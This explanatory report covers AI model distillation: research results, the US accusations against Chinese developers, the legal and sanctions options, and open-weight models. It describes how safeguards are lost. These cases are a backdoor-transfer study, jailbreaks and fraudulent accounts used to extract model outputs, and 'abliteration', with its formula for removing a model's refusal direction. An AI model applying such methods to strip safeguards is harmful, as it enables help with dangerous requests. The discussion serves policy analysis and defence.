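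The paper's best-known result comes from a separate experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a model that Alibaba had already specialised for mathematics. After distillation, it solved 13 of 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 12, but a difference of one problem means very little. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) points out that the teacher was o1-mini, not o1-preview. O1-mini solved 21, so the student remained well behind its teacher.

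### DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller students

DeepSeek distilled its own model, R1, which it had an undisputed right to do. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a set of 804,745 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek used an intermediate version of R1 to generate several solutions to each problem, and kept only those that were correct, readable and in a single language. The other 200,000 or so examples covered tasks such as writing and translation. DeepSeek then fine-tuned six open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families in two or three passes through the set.

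The paper does not give the students' scores before distillation. As a rough guide, the distilled 7-billion-parameter student scored 55.5% on the 2024 AIME, while Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, an earlier model of the same size and family, scored 7.9%. There is a better comparison for the 32-billion-parameter student, because DeepSeek also trained the same base model by large-scale reinforcement learning without distillation.

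| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | Graduate-level science, GPQA Diamond (%) | Programming, LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (final version) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

For a model of this size, copying R1's solutions worked much better than discovering solutions by trial and error. It also took little compute once the teacher existed. DeepSeek reported that creating the fine-tuning data took about 5,000 chip-hours, compared with 101,000 for training R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1. These figures exclude fine-tuning the students and pretraining either the teacher or the students.

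The student's size also made a large difference. The 1.5-billion-parameter student was trained on the same data as the 32-billion-parameter one but scored less than half as high on the AIME. Distillation thus lets a developer improve a good base model, but the developer still has to train or download one first.

### How much data is 16 million exchanges?

Anthropic says that three Chinese developers conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It does not give their length. If each came to 2,000 tokens, the total would be:

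16,000,000 × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens

Developers pretrain large models on something like 15 trillion tokens, so this would be about 0.2% of a pretraining set and could not replace pretraining. But post-training uses far less data, and 16 million is about 20 times the number of examples in the R1 set. The R1 examples were long, averaging 5,355 tokens, so the ratio in tokens is closer to 7.

At that assumed length, these figures are an upper bound on the useful material, because Anthropic counted raw exchanges, some of which would have produced wrong answers or only a grade, while DeepSeek counted its examples after filtering. One developer accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and another for about 150,000, less than a fifth of the size of the R1 set. But the Shanghai researchers noticeably changed a model's behaviour with 10,750 examples, so 150,000 well-chosen ones could be valuable.

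### What the student picks up

The student can learn more than the answers to its developer's questions. Li and colleagues trained students with up to 14 billion parameters by on-policy distillation and found that problems the teacher never solved were as useful for training as problems it always solved. The teacher's way of working through a problem seems to matter more than its final answer. Students trained only on mathematics in English also improved at mathematics in Chinese and at programming.

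This broad improvement depended on the teacher and student coming from the same base model. Such students approached the teacher's level even in subjects outside their training, while students built on a different base improved mainly on the kind of task they had practised. In one comparison, a less capable teacher that shared the student's base model produced a much stronger student than a more capable teacher that did not.

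A Chinese developer distilling Claude or GPT into its own model is in the second position. If Li and colleagues' result holds for large models, the developer would need to collect examples in each area where it wants to improve, because a few thousand mathematical solutions would not improve everything else. However, Li and colleagues used the teacher's probabilities and fairly small models, so their result may not apply directly to distillation through an API. The Shanghai student models, for instance, got better at planning after training only on mathematics, even though their teacher and base model had different origins.

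Distillation does not improve some abilities and can make others worse. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a large student model learned mathematics from a smaller specialist. Its score on GPQA Diamond rose from 38.9 to 54.4, but its score for following precise instructions fell from 26.3 to 25.9. Robustness, the ability to give the same answer when someone rewords or tampers with the question, does not transfer automatically. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a robust teacher can pass on part of its robustness if the developer designs the training for it, for example by including tampered questions.

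A distilled model can surpass its teacher, although Huang and colleagues argue that it never truly can. In the weak-to-strong experiment, the specialist teacher scored 51.8 on GPQA Diamond and its larger student scored higher after training, presumably because the student combined what it learned with knowledge it already had. A developer can also continue with reinforcement learning after distillation, which DeepSeek expected would improve its students substantially. Huang and colleagues' argument is more convincing for a developer that only distils, since it has to wait for someone else to build a better teacher. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) takes a similar middle position, saying that data from leading models is a fantastic start for training a model to reason but that the benefits of distillation are oversold.

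### Whether safeguards carry over

Anthropic warns that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. It gives no test results and has a commercial interest in discouraging the practice, but there is good reason to expect this. A developer that asks the teacher for solutions to programming problems will get few refusals and will probably delete those. The student's training data will therefore contain hardly any examples of the teacher refusing a dangerous request.

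Some safeguards also run on the provider's computers, outside the model, so a student model trained on its answers does not inherit them. DeepSeek's own service screens conversations for sensitive keywords and has a second model review the ones it flags. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, R1's safety score was 89.3% with this system and 35.0% without it. Much of the shortfall came from copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, so the lower score does not show how often R1 would help with serious crimes.

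Direct experiments on refusals are less common than experiments on ability. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teachers with a "backdoor", a hidden rule that made them refuse almost every time a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. Students trained on the teacher's text inherited little of this behaviour, while students trained on its probabilities could inherit substantially more. Ordinary safeguards might transfer better, because they respond to a wide range of dangerous requests rather than one secret trigger. Still, the experiment supports the idea that text alone is a poor way to pass on behaviour that appears only in rare situations.

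Distillation can also weaken the student's existing safeguards. In the Shanghai experiment, Qwen's score on WildSafety, a set of 200 safety questions, fell from 92% to 86.5%, although its training data contained only mathematics. That is 11 more unsafe answers, few enough that chance could explain some of the drop, and the score on another set rose slightly. Standard tests of ability would not reveal such changes. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that fairness and social bias can also shift during distillation without affecting the usual scores.

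A developer can add its own safeguards after distillation. DeepSeek trained R1 partly with a safety model based on 106,000 prompts whose answers it had labelled safe or unsafe. A distilled model's safety therefore depends heavily on how much work its developer puts into safeguards, and the teacher model's owner has no control over that.

### How providers try to stop it

A provider has to pick out distillation from millions of legitimate requests. A single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill, look like someone building a training set. Anthropic says it uses automated classifiers to find such patterns, including attempts to draw out the model's reasoning, and shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers. It has also tightened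 identity checks for the types of accounts that distillers abused most often.

To avoid detection, distillers spread their requests over many accounts and resellers and mix them with ordinary customers' traffic. Tougher checks would catch more of them but also inconvenience legitimate customers, some of whom send thousands of similar prompts to process documents or test software. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) describes this as a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to access, and says leading companies' efforts against misuse in general have had mixed success. CNAS considers current defences against distillation insufficient.

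Another approach is to make the answers less useful for training. The simplest way is to hide the reasoning trace, but this also prevents honest users from checking how the model reached its conclusion. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes using a language model to rewrite the traces so that they still make sense and lead to the right answer but teach a student much less. Simple written instructions to the rewriting model were enough for a strong effect, and the teacher's own performance stayed the same or improved. Rewriting traces would not stop a distiller that wants only final answers or grades.

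Ma and colleagues also used rewriting to add a watermark, a faint statistical pattern in the text that a student model picks up during training. The provider can later prompt a suspect model and test its answers for the pattern. In their tests, the researchers detected the watermark reliably, with almost no false alarms. A watermark cannot prevent distillation, but it could provide evidence for a lawsuit or a sanctions case that account records alone may not provide. It would be less reliable if the distiller rewrote the answers or mixed them with a lot of other data before training.

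Developers can also distil open-weight models, and account checks cannot prevent this. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert expects developers to use the strongest of these models as teachers more often, partly because they may be easier to distil. As this happens, it will become harder to tell from a model's abilities alone whether its developer ever used Claude or GPT.

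## The dispute over unauthorised distillation

It is hard to tell from a finished model whose outputs it was trained on, so American companies rely mainly on customer records when they accuse Chinese developers of distillation. The records show who opened an account, where the requests came from, how the customer paid and what they asked the model to do, but outsiders cannot inspect them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

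OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1. It told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but did not describe the evidence. OpenAI accused DeepSeek again in February 2026, as The Next Web reported.

Anthropic published much more detail that month. It alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for their 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the developers allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Each account averaged only about 670 exchanges, which a busy programmer could match, so Anthropic had to show that the accounts were linked.

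Anthropic says it linked the requests to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax through internet addresses, shared infrastructure and the technical data attached to each request, and that other companies had sometimes seen the same behaviour. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in a coordinated pattern, and Anthropic says it traced them to particular researchers. Data in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's requests fitted its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

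DeepSeek made the fewest requests, but it used some to have Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. It used others to get censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects. Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on programming and on agents, which are models that use other software to carry out a task in several steps.

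In June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign in a letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 fake accounts between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware. In September Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges by Chinese developers, according to The Business Times; VOA lists Z.AI and Moonshot among the developers it blamed. The new total is about 12 times the February figure, though better detection may explain part of the increase. OpenAI says it also stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and linked some of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

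Anthropic has since stopped customers from editing the earlier parts of a conversation, according to Zhou. A distiller could use an edited history to extract Claude's reasoning, which would otherwise stay hidden.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these claims and openly supports chip controls. But it was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it some reason not to exaggerate how easily competitors can copy its product. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asks how well the company's lead can withstand Chinese competition.

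### The White House memorandum

The White House took up the companies' complaints on 23 April 2026 in a memorandum called NSTM-4. Michael Kratsios, who signed it, alleged that groups, most of them Chinese, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts and "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's restrictions. He conceded that the copied models "do not replicate the full performance" of the originals, Asia Times reports. He also complained that copying could remove guardrails meant to keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

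Kratsios promised to share intelligence with American companies, help them coordinate with one another and develop defences with them. On punishment, he promised only that the administration would explore its options. Just Security recounts that the next day the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. This happened about three weeks before a planned summit between Trump and Xi.

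Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would worry Chinese laboratories. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the US think tank IAPS, called for specific penalties and a single policy on distillation and chip access. Antitrust law also hindered the promised coordination, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are competitors and were unsure how much information they could legally share. The Just Security article proposes official guidance like that of 2014, when the antitrust authorities confirmed that companies could share information about cyberattacks.

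### The September advisory

The government's fullest account is advisory AA26-251A, which the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued on 8 September 2026. The agencies accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens since late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes their central claim, that the distillation campaigns are "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The table combines details from CyberScoop and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

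| Company | American models it allegedly distilled | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Four versions of Claude, two of Gemini, five of GPT, and Grok 4 | Reasoning, legal work, writing, agents |
| Moonshot | 18 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Programming, mathematics, vision, reinforcement learning |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Customer service and agents |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini models, and the programming tool Claude Code | Training its M2 model |
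| StepFun | Several versions of Claude and GPT-5 | Programming and agents |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies also allege that the companies hid their requests by pooling premium subscriptions among many users, removing identifying data and buying cheap access from grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations". StepFun allegedly spread its requests over employees' accounts. MiniMax allegedly tried to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. If a provider blocked one route, software switched to another.

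The dates don't entirely fit the accusation against DeepSeek. According to SecureWorld, the agencies say the campaign contributed to the training of V3 and R1. DeepSeek released the first V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. But the models the agencies name include Anthropic's Claude 3.7, released in February 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August. Only some of the GPT-4 variants they name came out early enough that DeepSeek could have used them to train the original V3 or R1. DeepSeek released updated versions under both names later in 2025, so the agencies may have meant those.

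They also call the widely quoted $5.6 million cost of training V3 misleading, because it leaves out the "true cost" of distilled data. DeepSeek had multiplied V3's 2.8 million chip-hours by $2 an hour, and its paper stated that the result excluded earlier research and experiments. Buying distilled data would hardly have changed the sum. At $10 per million output tokens, the price of GPT-4o in late 2024, even 10 billion tokens would have cost:

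10,000 million tokens × $10 per million = $100,000

The agencies' objection is much stronger if "true cost" means what the American companies spent developing the teacher models, because DeepSeek would have paid almost none of that.

The amounts of data involved also cast doubt on the claim that distillation is the "core" of Chinese development, since billions of tokens would matter for post-training but could not replace pretraining. A Just Security article published before the advisory observed that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular company, although the article favours sanctions.

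The agencies are more cautious about Beijing's role. They write that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", and SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory. CyberScoop's summary goes further and says Chinese leaders tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it. The Chinese government knew of the accusations by the spring of 2026, because the State Department had sent it a message about them. Commerce Department officials also raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The agencies' claim therefore adds information mainly about the period before April, and it is still only an inference.

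### Secretly altered answers

The agencies advise providers to look for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, or that reach their maximum usage immediately rather than gradually. Their most controversial advice is to alter the answers that suspected distillers receive. A provider could make the reasoning shallower, vary the style or have the model reach the right answer by a different route. It would tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes but not the suspects, who might then move to new accounts.

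The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that a provider would be penalising customers on suspicion alone, and that those wrongly suspected would have no way of knowing. SecureWorld adds that now the advice is public, any heavy user may wonder whether it applies to them. The harm depends on what the provider changes. A company that relies on Claude to check contracts could tolerate a different writing style, but shallower reasoning might cause it to miss a problem.

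### What outsiders can check

Parts of an advisory from three security agencies closely resemble Anthropic's report. Both describe MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours, and both describe prompts asking a model to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it has already given. The agencies also cite industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts. They may have checked these claims against their own intelligence, but without the underlying evidence an outsider can't treat the advisory as independent confirmation of the company reports.

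Researchers can test the models for signs of distillation. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* cites a Chinese Academy of Sciences test in which Alibaba's Qwen-Max called itself Claude and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its maker. This suggests that their training data included answers from Claude and OpenAI's models. However, a model can also pick up the wrong name from the many chatbot conversations that people have posted online. In 2023, users found that Google's Gemini Pro sometimes identified itself in Chinese as Ernie, the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu.

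In material published with the *Nature* version of the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that web pages used to train V3 contained many answers from OpenAI's models. They said they had not deliberately added such answers during the final part of pretraining. They also told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Outsiders cannot verify these statements or OpenAI's accusation because DeepSeek has not published the training data.

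The best evidence from outside the American companies is a Reuters review, carried by The Straits Times in November 2026, of more than 300 Chinese documents, including academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government papers. Reuters found that distillation of American models had spread from university experiments into ordinary industrial use. Companies had developed software to automate it and employed specialists to prepare the training material. In one paper from February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company, described using GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents working on programming problems. They then trained a smaller model on the plans so that it could organise such work.

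These documents come from the Chinese side and many describe the practice openly, so it is fairly safe to conclude that distillation of American models is common in China. They give much less support to the charges that the six companies used fake accounts and extracted answers on an industrial scale. A university team that buys 10,000 answers and publishes its method is doing something quite different from a company that runs thousands of accounts under false names.

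The Jamestown Foundation describes a 2025 paper from the University of Science and Technology of China on making distillation harder for a model's defences to detect. Security researchers everywhere publish attacks so that others can develop defences. The paper therefore shows that the expertise exists, but not that any of the six companies used it.

### The Chinese replies

The Chinese government has answered the American accusations more readily than the companies have. After the September advisory, Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang rejected the charges and said they deliberately targeted the country's progress in AI, The Next Web reported. In a longer response, the Ministry of Commerce called distillation a neutral technique and the accusations a double standard. The Foreign Ministry attributed Chinese progress to self-reliance.

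None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web. TechInformed reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly replied to Anthropic's February report. Their silence isn't an admission, since a company facing possible sanctions has good reason to let its government respond.

Moonshot denied the accusation about its Kimi K3 model, telling Chinese media in July that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, the way the network's calculations are arranged, and not from distillation. Anyone can examine the architecture because Moonshot published the model. But a developer can improve the architecture and use distilled data in the same model, so real architectural changes would not rule out distillation. The American account is also limited by timing. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 only in June 2026, so its answers could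 have contributed to the last stage of K3's training at most.

Chinese officials have a stronger argument when they point out that American companies also learn from other people's work. CyberScoop notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing AI companies for training on their material without permission. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, describes a Western laboratory that could legally use Kimi to develop its own model, Inkling, although OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the equivalent use of GPT and Claude. The comparison weakens the idea that learning from a competitor's model is theft in itself, though it doesn't excuse the use of fake accounts.

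### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. Sequoia similarly attributes China's lead in open models partly to excellent researchers, strong pretrained models and substantial computing power.

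To settle this, a researcher would have to train the same model twice, once with the American models' answers and once without. Only the developer could run this test on a flagship model, and it has little reason to publish the result. Just Security notes in another article that the benefit probably also depends on the skill being copied and how well the developer can use the data.

Even the developer may find it hard to say how much a model depends on a teacher model. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes a team that uses GPT to produce training data for a small model that converts PDF files into clean text. The team runs that model on a huge collection of documents and trains a new model from scratch on the result. The new model is not trained on any of GPT's answers, but without GPT the team would have needed another way to prepare the data.

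Distillation probably saves Chinese developers considerable time in post-training, especially in reasoning and programming. It is unlikely to be the main reason for their overall progress, because they still have to design and pretrain their models.

### What American law allows

Reuters says distillation is not illegal, while CyberScoop, in its report on the advisory, calls the Chinese campaigns illegal. The disagreement is understandable, because a court would have to apply laws that Congress wrote for other problems.

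Copyright is the weakest basis for a lawsuit. American law protects works by human authors, and the US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing a prompt does not normally make someone the author of the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic also give customers any rights the companies have in the answers. Even if an answer were protected, copyright would cover its wording, not the problem-solving method the student model is supposed to learn. OpenAI would also have to argue that training on its text without permission is unlawful while defending its own training on other people's text.

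A claim for breach of contract is more straightforward, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms prohibit the practice. But a developer that buys answers from a reseller may never have accepted those terms. The provider would also have to prove its losses and collect any damages, and Chinese courts do not routinely enforce American judgments.

Copyright law can also limit what a contract may forbid. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a lawsuit by the social media company X against Bright Data, an Israeli company that collects public posts. X did not own the copyright in its users' posts, and the judge held that it could not use its terms of service to create a similar right for itself. OpenAI could reply that its models' answers are available only through an account, while anyone could read the posts without one.

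Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A company can hardly claim that its model's answers are secret when it sells them to any customer, and the federal statute permits reverse engineering. The model's hidden reasoning is more likely to qualify for protection because providers deliberately withhold it, and opening accounts under false names may count as "improper means" of obtaining it.

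A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Compulife v. Newman* in 2020. Competitors had used a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a website where anyone could look up a single quote, and the court held that taking so much of the database behind the website could be misappropriation. A distiller also collects many answers that anyone could buy individually. But Compulife stored its quotes in a database, whereas a language model produces its answers on request, so a judge might not accept the comparison.

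A trade-secret ruling would also bear on sanctions. A law that President Biden signed in January 2023 directs the president to sanction foreign companies that knowingly commit significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft threatens national security or the economy. The law would give the Treasury a specific basis for acting against distillation if the administration could identify the secret.

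The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond one's authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money did not violate the act, because he was entitled to use the database, even if not for that purpose. A customer with a valid account who trains a competing model on Claude's answers can make the same argument.

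That defence is much weaker for someone who keeps opening accounts after being banned, or who disguises their location to get around a regional block. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled against Power Ventures, which had kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its IP address. American companies therefore have a better case against the fake accounts than against the training itself. A developer could largely avoid a claim over fake accounts by getting the same answers from people who use their own accounts.

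### What a listing or sanctions would stop

BIS's current export controls do not cover distillation, according to Osmonbekov, so the administration would have to punish the companies by other means. Bessent named two, sanctions and Entity List designations, in a post on X on 23 July. China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026), published four days later, reports the Chinese response.

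Suppliers need a licence to sell a company on the Entity List many ordinary American products that it could otherwise buy freely. Because of the presumption of denial, a listed Chinese developer would also lose the case-by-case review now available for H200s. BIS can also add a "Footnote 4" designation, which extends the restrictions to more foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

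A listing would not stop the developer from buying Claude's answers through a reseller, because the Entity List restricts exports of items and an online answer is generally a service. It also would not stop Americans from downloading the developer's models. BIS added Z.AI, then known as Zhipu, to the list in January 2025 for allegedly supporting China's military modernisation. But if the September advisory is correct, Z.AI was still distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026.

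Treasury sanctions could do much more damage. In their strongest form they would freeze a company's property in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with it. Just Security expects them to disrupt payments, hosting and licensing, and suggests using them against the resellers as well. Alibaba, with its international business and New York listing, has far more to lose than DeepSeek, which is privately owned. But sanctions could not take back the answers a developer has already collected. Sanctions on one company also would not apply to other Chinese companies, which can learn from its published models and research.

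American companies would bear some of the burden. Cloud providers would have to check whether they were dealing with a listed developer or one of its affiliates, and industry groups have objected that this would be onerous. Companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models would face a harder problem, because blocking sanctions might make it unclear whether they could keep using those models. The main emergency-powers law behind US sanctions exempts "informational materials", but a court might not treat published weights as such.

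The most developed bill in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, introduced on 15 April 2026. It would give the administration 180 days to identify the companies responsible and the networks that supply them with fraudulent accounts. The committee for the Entity List would then vote on whether to add them. The president could freeze their property but would not have to. Just Security regards that discretion as useful leverage, since the president could withhold sanctions from a company that stopped unauthorised distillation and gave verifiable commitments. Supporters may try to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. They will have to reintroduce it if it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

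The administration does not appear to have listed any company for distillation as of early December 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the approved listings it was holding back in June included DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT. According to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*, BIS added no companies to the Entity List between October 2025 and 23 November 2026.

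The seven companies it added that day included Megaspeed and Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions. BIS cited the risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, but did not accuse Apex of any specific violation, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*. Alibaba called the listing a mistake, denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips and promised to challenge the decision.

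## Open-weight models and the case for and against restricting them

Sanctions and Entity List designations can damage a Chinese developer, but people who have downloaded its weights can keep running the model even if the developer goes out of business. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that the original developer can do little about these copies, so managing the risk also requires safeguards in the products and systems that use them.

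### What publishing the weights changes

The largest models are too big for an ordinary computer. The weights of a model with two trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, take up about 2,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone would take 15 of them. Most users of such a model rent chips or pay a company that hosts it.

Users can also change the weights, and this includes removing the model's refusals. One way is to fine-tune it on examples in which it complies with dangerous requests. Another, often called "abliteration", needs no such examples. Arditi and colleagues described the idea in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They gave a model harmful and harmless requests and recorded its activations, the lists of numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The difference between the two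 averages gave them a direction, r, which they then removed from every activation x:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and x · r̂ measures how far x points in the refusal direction. After the subtraction, x no longer points that way at all. Applying the subtraction largely stopped refusals in 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters and had little effect on their other abilities. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, estimates that stripping the safeguards from Z.AI's newest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

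Developers can make a model's safeguards harder to remove by keeping dangerous material out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still lacked knowledge of the subject after 10,000 steps of further training on such text, but they could use dangerous information included in the prompt. Filtering is harder to use against cyberattacks because finding a software flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it.

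### Why Chinese companies publish

A developer that publishes its weights gives up revenue, since other companies can host the model and charge for it. In return, Chinese companies have gained trust, brand recognition and users around the world, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A foreign business unwilling to send customer data to a server in China can run a Chinese model on American servers. Airbnb does this with Alibaba's Qwen, which powers its customer service agent. Airbnb told Reuters that it uses only a few Chinese models and runs them through approved US providers, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

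Publishing a model's weights also suits a developer that is short of chips, because the companies that host the model supply the computing power for their own customers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that open source also attracts talent, and that engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work.

The Chinese government encourages companies to publish open-weight models. The House committees quote a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a state academy who describe the approach as a way to create lasting dependence on Chinese technology. The committees conclude that publishing the models is a deliberate state strategy. They have good evidence of official support, but the companies also have commercial reasons to publish, and the academy's researchers do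 not necessarily speak for the government.

Developers of open-weight models earn money by charging for access to versions they host themselves. DeepSeek charges $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, and Alibaba can sell Qwen's users other cloud services. Some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. But the sums are small compared with what investors expect. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Commerce Department, reports in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of $65 billion in July 2026, about 620 times as much. The House committees say state investment funds and subsidised computing help the leading developers sustain heavy losses.

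Chinese models are clearly popular, though no single figure measures their use. In October 2026 they took the top three places by tokens processed on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives programmers access to many models. That ranking probably overstates the Chinese share of the whole market, because OpenRouter's customers like to compare prices and switch models, and its figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese developers' models made up about 17% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers' models, but download counts don't show how much a model is used afterwards.

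Downloads vary widely between releases. CAISI found that a month after its release in November 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same stage, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap by how long open models take to reach a level closed models have already reached. Epoch AI, a research organisation, put it at about four months in May 2026. Epoch's capabilities index combines the results of many benchmarks, so an open model can match a closed one overall and still be far behind on a particular task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, estimated a gap of four to seven months in July, but only for cyber tasks.

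CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. It estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind when it was released in April, according to CAISI (2026). Its method comes from the statistics of school exams. Each model has an ability, θ, each task has a difficulty, δ, and the model's probability of solving the task is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit all the results. It puts ability on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as good (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

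DeepSeek's own results, by contrast, put V4 Pro level with American models that were only about two months old. Both results can be accurate because they come from different tests. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, they scored 44% and 78%. One reason to trust CAISI's figure more is that a developer can't train for questions it has never seen. Another is that CAISI chose its tests before it had the results. But CAISI gave five subjects equal weight, and the gap is much smaller for someone who cares mostly about mathematics.

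Two months later Z.AI released GLM-5.2, which CAISI said was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar in cyber ability to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The GLM-5.2 gaps in the table are based on those release dates.

| Estimate | Comparison | Abilities | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
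| Epoch, May 2026 | Open and closed models | Many benchmarks | About 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | Five subjects | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | Cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |

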